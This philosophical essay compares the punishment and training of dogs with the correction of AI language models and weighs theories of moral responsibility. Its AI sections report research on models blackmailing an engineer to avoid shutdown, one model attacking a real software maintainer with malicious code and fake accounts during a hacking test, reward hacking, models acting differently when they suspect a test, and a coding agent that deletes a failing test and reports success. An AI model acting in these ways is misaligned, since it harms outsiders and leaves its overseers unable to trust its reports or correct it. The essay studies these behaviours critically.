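Even well-timed punishment can teach several different lessons. Solomon (1964) describes a hungry rat that has learned to run down an alley to a box of food. The experimenter removes the food and electrifies both the alley and the box, and the rat soon stays where it started. Psychologists call this passive avoidance. The rat has learned not to run, but nobody would say that it regards running as forbidden. A dog that stays away from the table may likewise have learned only not to approach it, or it may have learned that the table is dangerous only when its master is around.

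Experiments on forbidden food test whether a dog's obedience depends on being watched. In *Domestic dogs (Canis familiaris) are sensitive to the attentional state of humans* (2003), Call, Bräuer and colleagues ran trials in which a person forbade each of twelve dogs to take a visible piece of food. She then watched the dog, left the room, turned her back, busied herself with something else, or closed her eyes. When she was watching, the dogs took less food and approached it less directly.

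Schwab and Huber (2006), in *Obey or Not Obey?*, tried something similar with 16 dogs in their owners' living rooms. The owner told the dog to lie down, sometimes put its favorite food on the floor a meter and a half away, and then either watched the dog, read a book, watched television, turned around or left. With food on the floor, the dogs got up sooner and more often when the owner left than when the owner watched them. When a dog got up and ate the food, it moved sooner if the owner was reading or watching television than if the owner was looking at it.

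Dogs also seem to take some account of what people can see. Kaminski, Pitsch and Tomasello (2013), in *Dogs steal in the dark*, varied the lighting in a room where a person had forbidden a dog to take food. According to National Geographic (2013), the 84 dogs were four times as likely to steal when the room was dark. Their behavior depended on whether the food was lit, not on whether the person was. The dogs approached brightly lit food faster when they were alone, so wariness of the light itself doesn't explain the result. They may have understood that a person can't see food in the dark.

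Other results suggest that their understanding is patchy. In *Domestic dogs conceal auditory but not visual information from others*, Braeuer, Keckeisen and colleagues put forbidden food in a tunnel where the dog could reach it with a paw. The dogs could not see the experimenter while they reached for it, but she could see them, and they did not try to hide from her. Perhaps they judged what she could see by what they could see themselves. In *Can your dog read your mind?*, Udell, Dorey and Wynne found that dogs respond more to some visual signs that a person isn't paying attention than to others. We would expect this if each dog had learned from experience which signs meant that it could get away with something.

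If the test of an internalized norm is whether a dog keeps the rule when no one is watching, these dogs did badly. They might still have known there was a rule, just as a thief who waits until dark knows that the owner objects. Schlick's account requires only that the penalty change the dog's motives. Garthoff's requires that a transgressor be able to understand the rule, and Vargas's requires that a responsible agent care about the reasons behind it. The experiments fit a dog that understands the ban without accepting it, but they also fit one that has only learned when it is safe to eat.

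These experiments may not have fairly tested whether dogs internalize rules. People internalize norms over years, whereas most of these dogs had a few minutes to learn an arbitrary ban, sometimes from a stranger. Ostojić and colleagues mention evidence that dogs are more likely to forget or ignore a command after an interruption, such as the owner leaving and someone else coming in. Forgetting could explain some of what dogs did in empty rooms, though it doesn't easily explain why they stole more in the dark or behind someone's back. Better evidence might come from hidden cameras in the homes of dogs that have lived for years with a rule against getting on the sofa.

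Some dogs do leave food alone when nobody is there. Schwab and Huber began with 41 dogs and dropped 13 that did not get up and take the food within a minute of being left alone with it. This made sense for a study of attention, because a dog that never disobeys can't show when it prefers to disobey. But those 13 are the most interesting dogs for the question of internalized norms. They may have been keeping a rule, or they may have been anxious, lazy or very strictly trained, which were traits Schwab and Huber wanted to avoid.

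A dog's obedience might also come from something between fear and principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory on which a "sense of should" is a felt inclination to do what others expect. The theory's explanation is that brains try to avoid surprises, and people behave more predictably toward those who meet their expectations. A dog with this inclination might stay down out of something like a wish to keep life orderly, without picturing a scolding. It would then be acting on more than fear of a penalty, but it still wouldn't need any idea of why the food was off limits.

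### Whether rewards work as well as scolding

A forward-looking theorist needs to know whether scolding works better than the alternatives, since scolding is unpleasant for the dog. In *Does training method matter?* (2020), Vieira de Castro and colleagues compared 92 pet dogs from seven training schools. Forty-two came from schools that used rewards, 22 from schools that mixed in some aversive methods, such as jerks on the leash, and 28 from schools that relied heavily on them. Dogs in the last group were more often tense during training, and the stress hormone cortisol rose more in their saliva afterward than in the reward group.

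The effects seemed to last beyond the lesson. The dogs learned that a bowl in one place held food and a bowl in another was empty. Vieira de Castro and colleagues then put bowls between the two places and timed how long the dogs took to reach them. Dogs from the harshest schools were slower than dogs from the reward schools, as if they expected less. However, the owners had chosen the schools. People with difficult dogs may prefer strict trainers, and people who prefer strict trainers may also be stricter at home, so the schools may not have caused the whole difference.

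That study measured welfare. China, Mills and Cooper published a more useful comparison for obedience the same year, with 63 dogs that had problems such as not coming when called. One group worked with trainers who used electric collars, another with the same trainers without the collars, and a third with trainers who focused on rewards. The reward group did at least as well as the others on "come" and "sit", and better on some measures. *Beware the misdirection offense*, a 2018 editorial in the Journal of Veterinary Behavior, endorses a review of evidence that shock is an ineffective and dangerous remedy for unwanted behavior.

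A newer experiment supports the opposite conclusion for one kind of behavior. Johnson and Wynne (2024) tried to stop 19 dogs from chasing a fast-moving lure. The dogs that wore shock collars learned to hold back within days, while the dogs rewarded with food did not. The shocked dogs yelped but showed few other signs of distress. The groups were tiny, and trainers who use food might say that a few days is too short for their method. Still, dogs may find chasing more rewarding than food. If a dog is likely to run after sheep or into traffic, its owner could have a forward-looking reason to use something unpleasant.

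None of these studies tests an ordinary scolding on its own, and a scolding is much milder than a shock. But for stealing chops, at least, the owner can easily reward the dog for lying on its mat while people eat, and keep the chops out of reach until it learns. Unlike a scolding, this shows the dog what to do instead. If it works as well as scolding, Schlick and Smart should recommend it, because on their view the only reason to make the dog uncomfortable is to improve its behavior.

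This doesn't answer Campbell's objection to the moral influence theory. The theory bases responsibility on responses to rewards as well as punishment, so a dog that responds well to biscuits is also responsible by its standard. Evidence in favor of rewards therefore gives the theorist a reason not to scold the dog, but no reason to call it blameless. Responding to rewards doesn't show that the dog understands the rule, either. To test this, the owner could stop giving biscuits and see how long the dog stays on its mat.

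### Guide dogs that refuse a command

Guide dogs are the hardest case for the view that training only attaches rewards and punishments to acts. If a blind woman at a curb tells her dog to go forward when an electric car she can't hear is coming, the dog stays where it is or blocks her way. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. A dog that had learned only to obey would step into the road.

The dog might seem to understand what commands are for. On this explanation, it has learned that its job is to get its handler somewhere safely, and it sees that going forward would defeat that purpose. Garthoff could call this successful instruction, since the trainer has improved the dog's ability to reason about what to do. The dog's obedience would also be quite unlike that of the dogs that stole in the dark, because it would be breaking a rule as stated in order to serve the rule's purpose.

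A conditioning theorist can explain the same refusal without mentioning purposes. Trainers stage encounters with moving cars and reward the dog for stopping, even when they have just told it to go. The dog learns that obeying "forward" brings a reward when the road is clear and that stopping brings one when a car is near. When the command and the car signal different responses, the dog follows the signal with the stronger history of reward. A driver who stops at a red light while his passenger shouts "Go!" may be responding just as automatically.

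The dog's own fear of cars can't be the whole explanation, because guide dogs also steer their handlers around low branches that would hit a person but not a dog. Trainers teach this too, for example by stopping at the branch and rewarding the dog for finding a way around it. The dog may therefore have learned to go around overhanging things when it is in harness, without thinking about its handler's head.

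Researchers could separate the explanations by testing the dog with a type of hazard that it had never met in training, that threatened only the handler, and that the dog had no reason of its own to avoid. A refusal on the first encounter would be hard to explain by past rewards. They could also test a familiar signal without the danger, such as a car moving behind a solid barrier. A dog that understood the danger should be readier to go forward there than one that had only learned to stop for moving cars. Striking stories about individual guide dogs are less helpful, because researchers can seldom reconstruct everything the dog learned beforehand.

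Even a dog that passed both tests might know only what would hurt its handler and how to prevent it. That is still much more than the rat in the alley knows, and if the dog also cared about her, Rowlands would have reason to call it a moral subject. If the dog then saw a squirrel and pulled her into the road, on Garthoff's account it would have transgressed, and she may rebuke it. The guide dog school would probably retrain it or find it another home, and nobody there would demand an explanation from it.

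## What correction and training change in an AI system

A guide dog that stops at the curb may understand what the command "forward" is for, or it may only have learned which signals to follow. It is similarly unclear whether correcting an AI system stops only the behavior that prompted the correction or changes what the system does wherever the same reasons apply. To find out, researchers can restart the system from the same moment hundreds of times with one thing changed, which dog trainers can't do with a dog. But unlike a dog, the system may suspect it is in an experiment.

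Most of the evidence concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. A language model learns from a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and it writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are set during training, and on its context, the text it is working from. People can correct the model by changing either.

### Correcting a model in conversation

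Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to check her household accounts, and it replies that everything adds up when one of the sums is wrong. She points out the mistake and tells it to stop flattering her. Her complaint is now part of the context, so the next answers will probably be blunter, but the model's parameters have not changed. If she starts a new conversation the next day, the model will be as likely to flatter her as before, unless the company's software has saved a note of her complaint and adds it to the new context. Her complaint does not improve the answers that other users get.

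A rebuke can also disappear in the middle of a task. A context holds a limited amount of text, so during a long task the software often replaces the earlier part with a summary. A rebuke that the summary leaves out has no further effect. Dogs forget scoldings too, but a scolding that a dog remembers has changed its brain.

Within a conversation, this kind of correction is less like conditioning than most of what an owner can do with a dog. The woman can explain what was wrong without rewarding or punishing the model, and it may then be franker about her plan to open a restaurant, which she didn't mention when she complained. That makes the correction look more like what Garthoff calls instruction, though the model starts afresh with every conversation.

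### Learning from human ratings

To correct a model lastingly, developers have to change its parameters. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. For the woman's accounts, it would go like this:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request. Answer A points out the wrong sum, and answer B says that the accounts look fine.
2. People compare the answers. Suppose three out of four prefer A.
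3. Developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict such choices by giving each answer a score. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the usual formula puts the chance that someone prefers A at 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Scores of 1.1 for A and 0 for B give 75 percent, which matches the raters.
4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and a training program adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

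Suppose the language model starts by giving answer A 40 percent of the time and B 60 percent. Its average score is 0.4 × 1.1, or 0.44, so A scores 0.66 above the average and B scores 0.44 below it. With a step size of 1, a single adjustment raises A's share to about 53 percent. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because training on the score without a limit tends to produce strange answers that the reward model overrates. With a penalty strength of 1, the best trade-off between score and penalty triples the odds of A against B, from 2:3 to 2:1, and A's share settles at 67 percent.

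Training a model on raters' preferences resembles operant conditioning because what follows a behavior changes how often it occurs, and nobody tells the learner why. An answer that raters prefer for its honesty may also be longer or more polite than the alternative. If raters tend to prefer long answers, the model will learn to write long answers as well as honest ones. Similarly, a dog that gets a biscuit for lying on its mat by the kitchen door may learn only to lie near the door.

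A dog eats the biscuit, but a language model doesn't receive anything it could enjoy, since the score goes to the training program. Schlick thought punishment worked by giving the offender a motive. That describes dog training better than language model training, which can change what a model does whether or not it wants a high score. Unlike a dog, the model has already learned from many passages in which people explain what is wrong with flattery, so rewarding it for pointing out a wrong sum might also make it more candid about a bad poem.

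### When people use rewards as messages

People often use rewards to communicate. In *People Teach with Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho and colleagues (2019) asked people to train a virtual dog to walk home along a path without going through the garden, and tested whether they used rewards as incentives or as messages. A teacher using incentives would make sure that walking home brought the dog more reward than anything else, while a teacher sending messages would comment on each step and trust the dog to work out what the comments meant. Across three sets of experiments, people strongly tended to use rewards as messages.

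Teaching by feedback goes wrong if the learner treats the feedback as plain reward. Suppose a teacher gives a dog 2 points for each step along the path home and takes away 1 point for each step back. A program in the dog's place that only collects points can step forward and back all afternoon, gaining 1 point each time. Going home would end the game after a few steps, so the program learns to pace in front of the house. A child would have understood the points to mean "Yes, that way" and gone in.

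These teachers seem to have expected a dog to understand more than Jefferson thinks people expect when they punish one. But people may treat a dog on a screen differently from a real one. People may naturally address any learner as someone who will understand the point.

Learning from human ratings uses feedback both as information and as a reward. The reward model uses the ratings as information about what people prefer, which is close to reading them as messages. Training then changes the AI system to increase the score it gets from the reward model. Suppose raters like confident answers because they assume that a confident writer knows the subject. The developers may have meant to reward knowledge, but training can make the system sound confident about things it doesn't know. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the program that paces in front of the house is another example.

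### Training on reasons and training on examples

If nobody tells the learner why an answer was good, an obvious remedy is to include the reasons in the training. The AI company Anthropic tried this with its Claude models, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers tested models on fictional dilemmas in which a model could do something harmful to achieve its goal. In one, the model handles a company's email and discovers that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, chose the harmful option 22 percent of the time on average.

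Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples much like the tests, in which an AI assistant always left the harmful option alone. This lowered the rate of harmful choices only to 15 percent. When they rewrote the examples so that the assistant also reasoned about its values and gave good reasons for its behavior, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

The researchers next used examples unlike the tests. In these, a human user faces the dilemma, such as whether to get around some form of oversight for the sake of a reasonable goal, and the model only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of these examples worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of misbehavior, where training on the test-like examples had hardly helped. The quality of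 the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, a model rewrote each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19 percent, almost as bad as with no training.

In another experiment, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

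Training a model on examples of refusing to blackmail is like forbidding a boy to hit his sister, a rule he can obey while still pinching her. Training it on advice about other people's dilemmas is more like getting him to see what is wrong with hurting her. Vargas and Jefferson should be pleased that the second kind of training carries over better, but this doesn't show that blame makes the difference, because the model improved through examples and explanations without anyone blaming it. That supports the suspicion that a child who gets both a scolding and an explanation may learn mainly from the explanation.

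The results also make it hard to dismiss all training of AI systems as conditioning. In the first three experiments, a training program adjusted the parameters to make the example answers more likely. It used the same method whether or not the answers contained reasons, and only the text differed. With a dog, conditioning and instruction seem to be different activities, but the same mechanical procedure may either condition or instruct a language model.

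It is less clear whether the model now acts *for* the reasons it gives. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that untrained models treat the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and behave as AI characters usually do in science fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this suspicion. Good stories might then work by giving the model a better character to imitate. The model would then be rather like Fred, who picked up his belief in equality from the people around him and might have picked up a worse one elsewhere. Models trained on the constitution also answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, as a schoolboy who can recite his school's values may do when asked about the school's views and his own.

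Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, gave a more pessimistic summary. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which found that some kinds of training carry over better than others, but it suggests that even the better kinds still fall well short.

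A dog that sits reliably in the kitchen may ignore the same command in the park, so trainers practice it in many places. Kutasov and colleagues think the safety training of the Claude 4 models similarly failed to carry over to new settings. The training consisted almost entirely of chats, while the dilemmas used to test the models required them to send emails and use other tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats helped, even though the models never needed to use them.

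### A model that attacked someone outside the exercise

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving a piece of data from a practice network. The testers had left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards against hacking were off. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. No real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs.

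The model had described the maintainer in its reasoning as a simulated character. If it had simply been mistaken, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this without internet access in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They returned to the point just before the attack, where the model was working from a summary of what it had done, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

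With about four pieces of this information added, the model said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16 added, it still went on with the attack in all 25 runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in only three of 25.

So a prohibition worked far better than the facts that made it reasonable. A dog may likewise ignore a puppy's yelps but let go of it when its owner says "Leave it". A more charitable explanation is that the model still took the whole situation for a game, so only the prohibition changed what it was supposed to do. A person playing a video game may ignore the information that a villager is innocent, because the villager doesn't exist, but will take notice of a rule against attacking villagers. However, the same model, working from the same summary, said that a real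 person would get hurt, which counts against this explanation.

Anthropic's replays, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), suggest that moral considerations can make a difference if they come early. From early points in the run, the model began the attack in 83 percent of replays. This fell to 13 percent when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped by itself in 2 percent of replays, and in only 5 percent when Anthropic edited the record to show that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" had built up. But the two edits differed in more than timing. The early one put the moral point into the model's own reasoning, while the later one only gave the model evidence from which it could have inferred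 that point.

Anthropic probably taught Mythos 5 some ethical reasoning. In May 2026, a month before the model came out, Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the company had used their methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. If it did the same with Mythos 5, the training seems to have improved the model's answers to direct questions more than its behavior in the middle of a long, difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over unevenly in this way, but they could not confirm it without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

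### What happens when the learner suspects a test

A dog's owner can test whether it has internalized a rule by leaving the room and hiding a camera. It is harder to hide a test from a language model, because any detail of the task may give the test away. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated exercises like the one in July. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while three newer Claude models did so in 1 percent or fewer. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2 percent of runs. They may have better principles, or they may have behaved well because they suspected a test, like the dogs that left food alone while their owners watched.

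A model that suspects the people it deals with are simulated can look worse than it is, because it may do things to them that it wouldn't do to real people. A model's remarks about being in a test can therefore cast doubt on both good and bad results, depending on what it thinks the test is for. UK AISI still wants testers to take bad behavior seriously when a model has said that its surroundings are simulated. This is sensible, because the model in July called a real person simulated on poor grounds.

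Remarks like these are only part of the evidence, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Researchers can partly make up for the missing written reasoning by examining a model's internal activity. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic did this and found that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that affect a choice. The figure for three earlier models was 32 to 36 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, and without that information we can't tell how much to discount the good results.

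Under Claude's constitution, Claude should behave the same way whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. A model that had internalized this could suspect a test and still give honest results, but a model that hadn't might produce the same results. Good behavior during a suspected test is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has internalized the principle.

Dogs put on a guilty look when someone is there to scold them. In contrast, Anthropic's study of some related incidents found that Mythos 5 admitted the possibility of harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

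For an AI system, the closest equivalent to a hidden camera is a record of work that nobody set up as a test of conduct. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from training and from tests of other things, for cases in which its models had reached the internet. It found four incidents of unauthorized access to other people's systems and nothing else as serious. This is only partly reassuring because most of those tasks probably offered no temptation, just as most footage of a dog in a kitchen would show no food within its reach.

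### Whether AI systems are weak-willed

These experiments count against Altehenger and Menges's claim that AI systems have no weakness of will and so will change their behavior once they have learned their lesson. Mythos 5 agreed, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, then attacked when it resumed its task, much like the drinker in their example. In the replays by Järviniemi and colleagues, five of the six other models compared often did the same. The result depends somewhat on the question. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

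The model's behavior may be closer to thoughtlessness than to weakness of will, though. A weak-willed man knows what he should do while he is reaching for the bottle, but the model gave its answer in one run of the scenario and attacked in another, often without considering the harm at all. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model.

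When Mythos 5 did consider whether the maintainer was real, it tended to talk itself into concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave on this question. All of them favored that conclusion, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model tested. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, so its maintainer must be an AI agent, although plenty of human programmers keep such files. Another was that a responsible exercise would never involve attacking a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which was in doubt.

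Anthropic found further signs of this in one of the related incidents. Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize that the system was real when they were shown the same evidence without the task that had led up to it. The model was evidently able to interpret the evidence correctly, but it did so less reliably when the correct interpretation would have meant giving up on the task.

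Altehenger and Menges could reply that a model that behaves like this hasn't learned its lesson yet. That defends the claim only if learning a lesson requires changing the behavior, and by that standard the drinker hasn't learned his lesson either. A more useful reply would be that developers can train the fault away. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning of this kind, and its newer models show less of it. People can overcome weakness of will with practice too, but a developer who succeeds with one model has improved every copy of it.

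It is hard to tell whether blaming an AI system has corrected it. A chatbot that accepts a rebuke and explains what it did wrong has shown that it can judge the case when asked. To find out whether it will act on that judgment, someone has to give it a long task in which repeating the wrong would be useful, preferably one that doesn't look like a test.

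## Whether trained animals and AI systems fall in the same category

A search-and-rescue dog that finds a child under a collapsed house has done something good, and its handler will praise it. But the search is a game to the dog, and hardly anyone thinks it deserves the credit a firefighter would. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, use such dogs to argue that something can be a source of moral good or evil without being responsible for it, and they think the same is true of many AI systems. If so, trained dogs and trainable AI systems might share a category between thermostats and persons. Feedback can improve both, neither is responsible, and people answer for what they do.

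### Sources of good and evil

Floridi and Sanders count something as an agent if it changes in response to its surroundings, can also change without outside prompting, and can change the rules it follows through experience. An ordinary thermostat meets only the first condition, while a dog and many AI systems meet all three. They call an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil, though most philosophers reserve that term for agents who are responsible.

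In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents", Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders use a hospital example to show how little moral agency depends on an agent's inner life. Two agents, H and W, look after patients. Each keeps track of a patient's health, makes its own decisions, and learns from treatments that failed. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human being and the other is a machine. Floridi and Sanders argue that anyone who can't tell which is which should accept that machines can be moral agents too.

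People can act against a source of evil without blaming it. According to Floridi and Sanders, people can modify a harmful AI system, disconnect it from other systems, or delete it without keeping a copy. Similarly, they can retrain, muzzle or put down a dangerous dog.

A forward-looking theorist could use this idea to deal with the case of Campbell's dog. Whether or not the dog is responsible, its master has a reason to correct it because it took the chops and will probably do it again. But Schlick and Smart can't say this without giving up the moral influence theory, which ties being responsible to there being a reason to correct.

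Floridi and Sanders also place companies, email filters, and an imaginary hospital thermostat that looks after patients' well-being in the same category as dogs and chatbots. They judge an agent's morality by whether a score stays within a limit that people set. If people will tolerate an email filter that misplaces 1 percent of messages, and it misplaces 1.2 percent, then it is morally evil by this standard, though most people would just call it a bad filter. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) objects that something can play a role in a moral situation without being a moral agent in the strict sense.

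Floridi and Sanders excuse dogs and AI systems for different reasons. They say people don't blame AI systems because these systems "lack a psychological component". They excuse a dog, which plainly has a psychology, because it is only playing a game. If they are right about both, dogs and AI systems differ in the respect that mattered to Schlick, who thought punishment worked by changing motives.

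### Feeling without arguments, and arguments without feeling

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma points out that dogs and people both act, whereas a tree that grows leaves does not. Only people can deliberate about reasons, so dogs are agents but not rational agents. A language model seems to be the reverse case, because it can discuss the reasons for and against a plan at length, but philosophers disagree about whether it acts.

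*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within rigid boundaries set by their programmed objectives. This is hard to reconcile with systems that reach a goal in ways their developers never intended and would have forbidden. Formosa and colleagues could reply that the goal still came from someone else, but a sheepdog also pursues goals a farmer gave it, and few people doubt that it acts.

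Dogs can suffer, and some of them seem to care when others do. Whether any language model feels or cares is disputed, and a model's output on the subject is poor evidence. A model trained on human writing can produce "That hurt my feelings" whether or not it has feelings, because people often write such things. A puppy does not learn to yelp by copying injured animals, so its yelp is better evidence of distress than the model's sentence is.

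Asking the model doesn't help much either. Baďurová (2024), in *Animals and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes ChatGPT's answer when asked whether it considers itself a moral agent. The answer was no, with a warning that its replies should not be taken for genuine moral reasoning. If that is true, its denial is weak evidence.

Rowlands would find more to respect in the dog on the highway in Chile, which may have acted on a moral reason it couldn't state, than in Claude Mythos 5, which could state a moral reason in the UK AISI exercise but attacked anyway. On his account, something that talks well about moral reasons but is never moved by them is neither a moral subject nor a moral agent. That doesn't have to exclude every AI system, since a model that has learned not to blackmail people may sometimes refrain because of the harm blackmail would do.

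If the sensitivity to moral reasons that Rowlands requires of a moral subject need not involve feeling, a good smoke alarm comes close to qualifying, because it responds reliably to a danger and others can say whether it should have gone off. Rowlands can exclude the alarm by requiring emotion, but that would also exclude any AI system that has none. He could instead require a more flexible response, such as noticing many kinds of harm and finding new ways to prevent them, which a language model might do better than a dog.

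In the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that a moral agent need not be conscious. If Tommy destroys a house, whether Tommy has done wrong depends on whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human being. Semler calls those whose actions can be morally wrong "deontic moral agents", and those whom others can properly hold responsible "responsible moral agents". An agent can therefore do wrong without being responsible for it. This middle category is narrower than the one Floridi and Sanders propose, and it excludes the wind and the email filter.

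Semler thinks AI systems could in principle be moral agents of both kinds but that existing ones are neither. Semler argues in the thesis that language models and systems that learn through rewards have no mental states, so they can't act intentionally, and that they have only minimal moral competence. Dogs have a stronger claim to mental states, since hardly anyone doubts that they want things. To be morally competent, they would also have to respond to moral reasons, and the evidence that they do is much better for reasons involving pain than for reasons involving property.

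AI systems have become far more capable since Semler finished the thesis in January 2025. A system could become much better at its tasks without acquiring mental states, so this progress doesn't refute the argument about mental states. The argument about moral competence depends more on what systems can do, and the newer evidence, from Anthropic's training experiments and the UK AISI exercise, is mixed. Semler thinks that even if later systems become moral agents, those without consciousness will be unable to fill some roles in the moral community.

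### Whether people should include dogs and machines

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) propose to ask how far people *should* include machines in practices such as holding one another responsible, instead of starting with what goes on inside a dog or a machine. They find the debate about artificial moral agents stuck between two views. On the standard view, which Deborah Johnson defends, a moral agent's own beliefs and desires must cause what it does. On the functionalist view of Floridi and Sanders, the right kind of behavior is enough. The two sides often mean different things by "moral agent", and their dispute gives little guidance to, say, a hospital about to introduce a care robot.

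Behdadi and Munthe mention a suggestion by the philosopher John Sullins that people could view machines as they view dogs bred and trained for particular tasks. They think children may be a better comparison for very advanced systems, because people gradually hold children more responsible as they develop. This comparison should appeal to Jefferson, who justifies blaming a small child partly by what the child will become. But the child who is scolded is the same one who grows up, whereas developers often replace a model with a new one, so complaints about a model may improve only its successor.

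Some philosophers would hold machines responsible because doing so serves useful purposes, which raises Campbell's problem again. Behdadi and Munthe ask whether people should then also hold infants responsible whenever that is useful, and Campbell could have asked the same about his dog. Behdadi and Munthe also describe a "demarcation problem". A test strict enough to exclude machines may also exclude some human beings who should be included, while a test loose enough to include all of them may admit some machines. For example, a test of the ability to discuss reasons would admit chatbots and exclude people who have never been able to speak. A test of whether someone cares about others would include many of those people, but it would probably also admit some dogs.

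In the doctoral thesis, Behdadi concludes that the practice-focused approach makes moral agency in both animals and AI systems more plausible than people commonly assume. The conclusion is cautious, and the evidence for animals differs from the evidence for AI systems. Dogs respond to each other's protests during play without having learned to do so from people, whereas AI systems have learned human practices from human writing. A chatbot's apology is more articulate than Jethro's bow to Zeke, but the chatbot could have learned to apologize without learning to care about the norm it broke.

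Behdadi argues in *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency* that people have some reason to treat every moral patient as a moral agent in one respect, as someone who makes claims on them. This argument also clearly applies to dogs. An owner who sees her dog only as something to look after will ask what keeps it healthy. If she also sees it as making claims on her, she will ask how it would react to her actions and whether she could justify them to it. Behdadi argues that these questions make people notice morally important things they would otherwise miss.

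One of Behdadi's examples comes from dog training. Some trainers teach a dog to rest its chin on a surface to signal that it is ready for something unpleasant, such as grooming. The dog can then control when the procedure starts and stops. People who teach this method say it encourages trainers to ask dogs questions instead of giving them commands. None of this requires blaming the dog, and Behdadi says explicitly that people need not treat every moral patient as a target of blame.

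The argument supports an AI system only if the system is a moral patient, meaning that its interests matter morally. A dog qualifies because it can suffer, even though it can't argue for its own rights, and being able to argue for them would not be enough to qualify a chatbot.

Even if it is good for people to *imagine* a dog's complaints, that doesn't show that the dog is making any. Behdadi notes that people can also imagine the complaints of the dead and of future generations, who can't take part in any practice now. Schlick and Smart inferred a person's responsibility from the benefits of punishing them, and Behdadi similarly argues from the benefits of treating someone as making claims to ascribing some agency. Behdadi might accept the comparison, since the paper is about what people have reason to ascribe, but a critic can still ask whether the ascription is true.

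### A stolen meal, a deleted test and an empty till

These theories are easier to compare when they are applied to the same cases. Suppose a dog steals its master's chops. A programmer asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software, to make a program pass all its tests, which are short checks that the program works. One test keeps failing, so the agent deletes it and reports that every test passes. An employee takes fifty dollars from a shop's till. The baseline case is a thermostat that overheats a room.

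Most of the philosophers in the table have not discussed all four cases. Many of the verdicts are therefore inferred from what they say elsewhere.

| Theory | Thermostat | Dog | Coding agent | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlick and Smart | Not responsible | Responsible | Responsible if it has motives | Responsible |
| Vargas and Jefferson | Not responsible | Not responsible | Responsible if it can act on the moral reasons it gives | Responsible |
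| Rowlands | Not a moral subject | Moral subject, but not to blame | Moral subject only if moral reasons sometimes move it | To blame |
| Altehenger and colleagues | Not blameworthy | Not blameworthy | Blameworthy if it has desires | Blameworthy |
| Behdadi | Takes no part in the practice | May take part, but probably not over chops | Takes part if it has internalized the norm | Takes part |
| Floridi and Sanders | Not a moral agent | Source of harm, not responsible | Source of harm, not responsible | Source of harm and responsible |
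| Semler | Not a moral agent | Did no wrong if it can't respond to ownership | Not a moral agent | Did wrong and is responsible |

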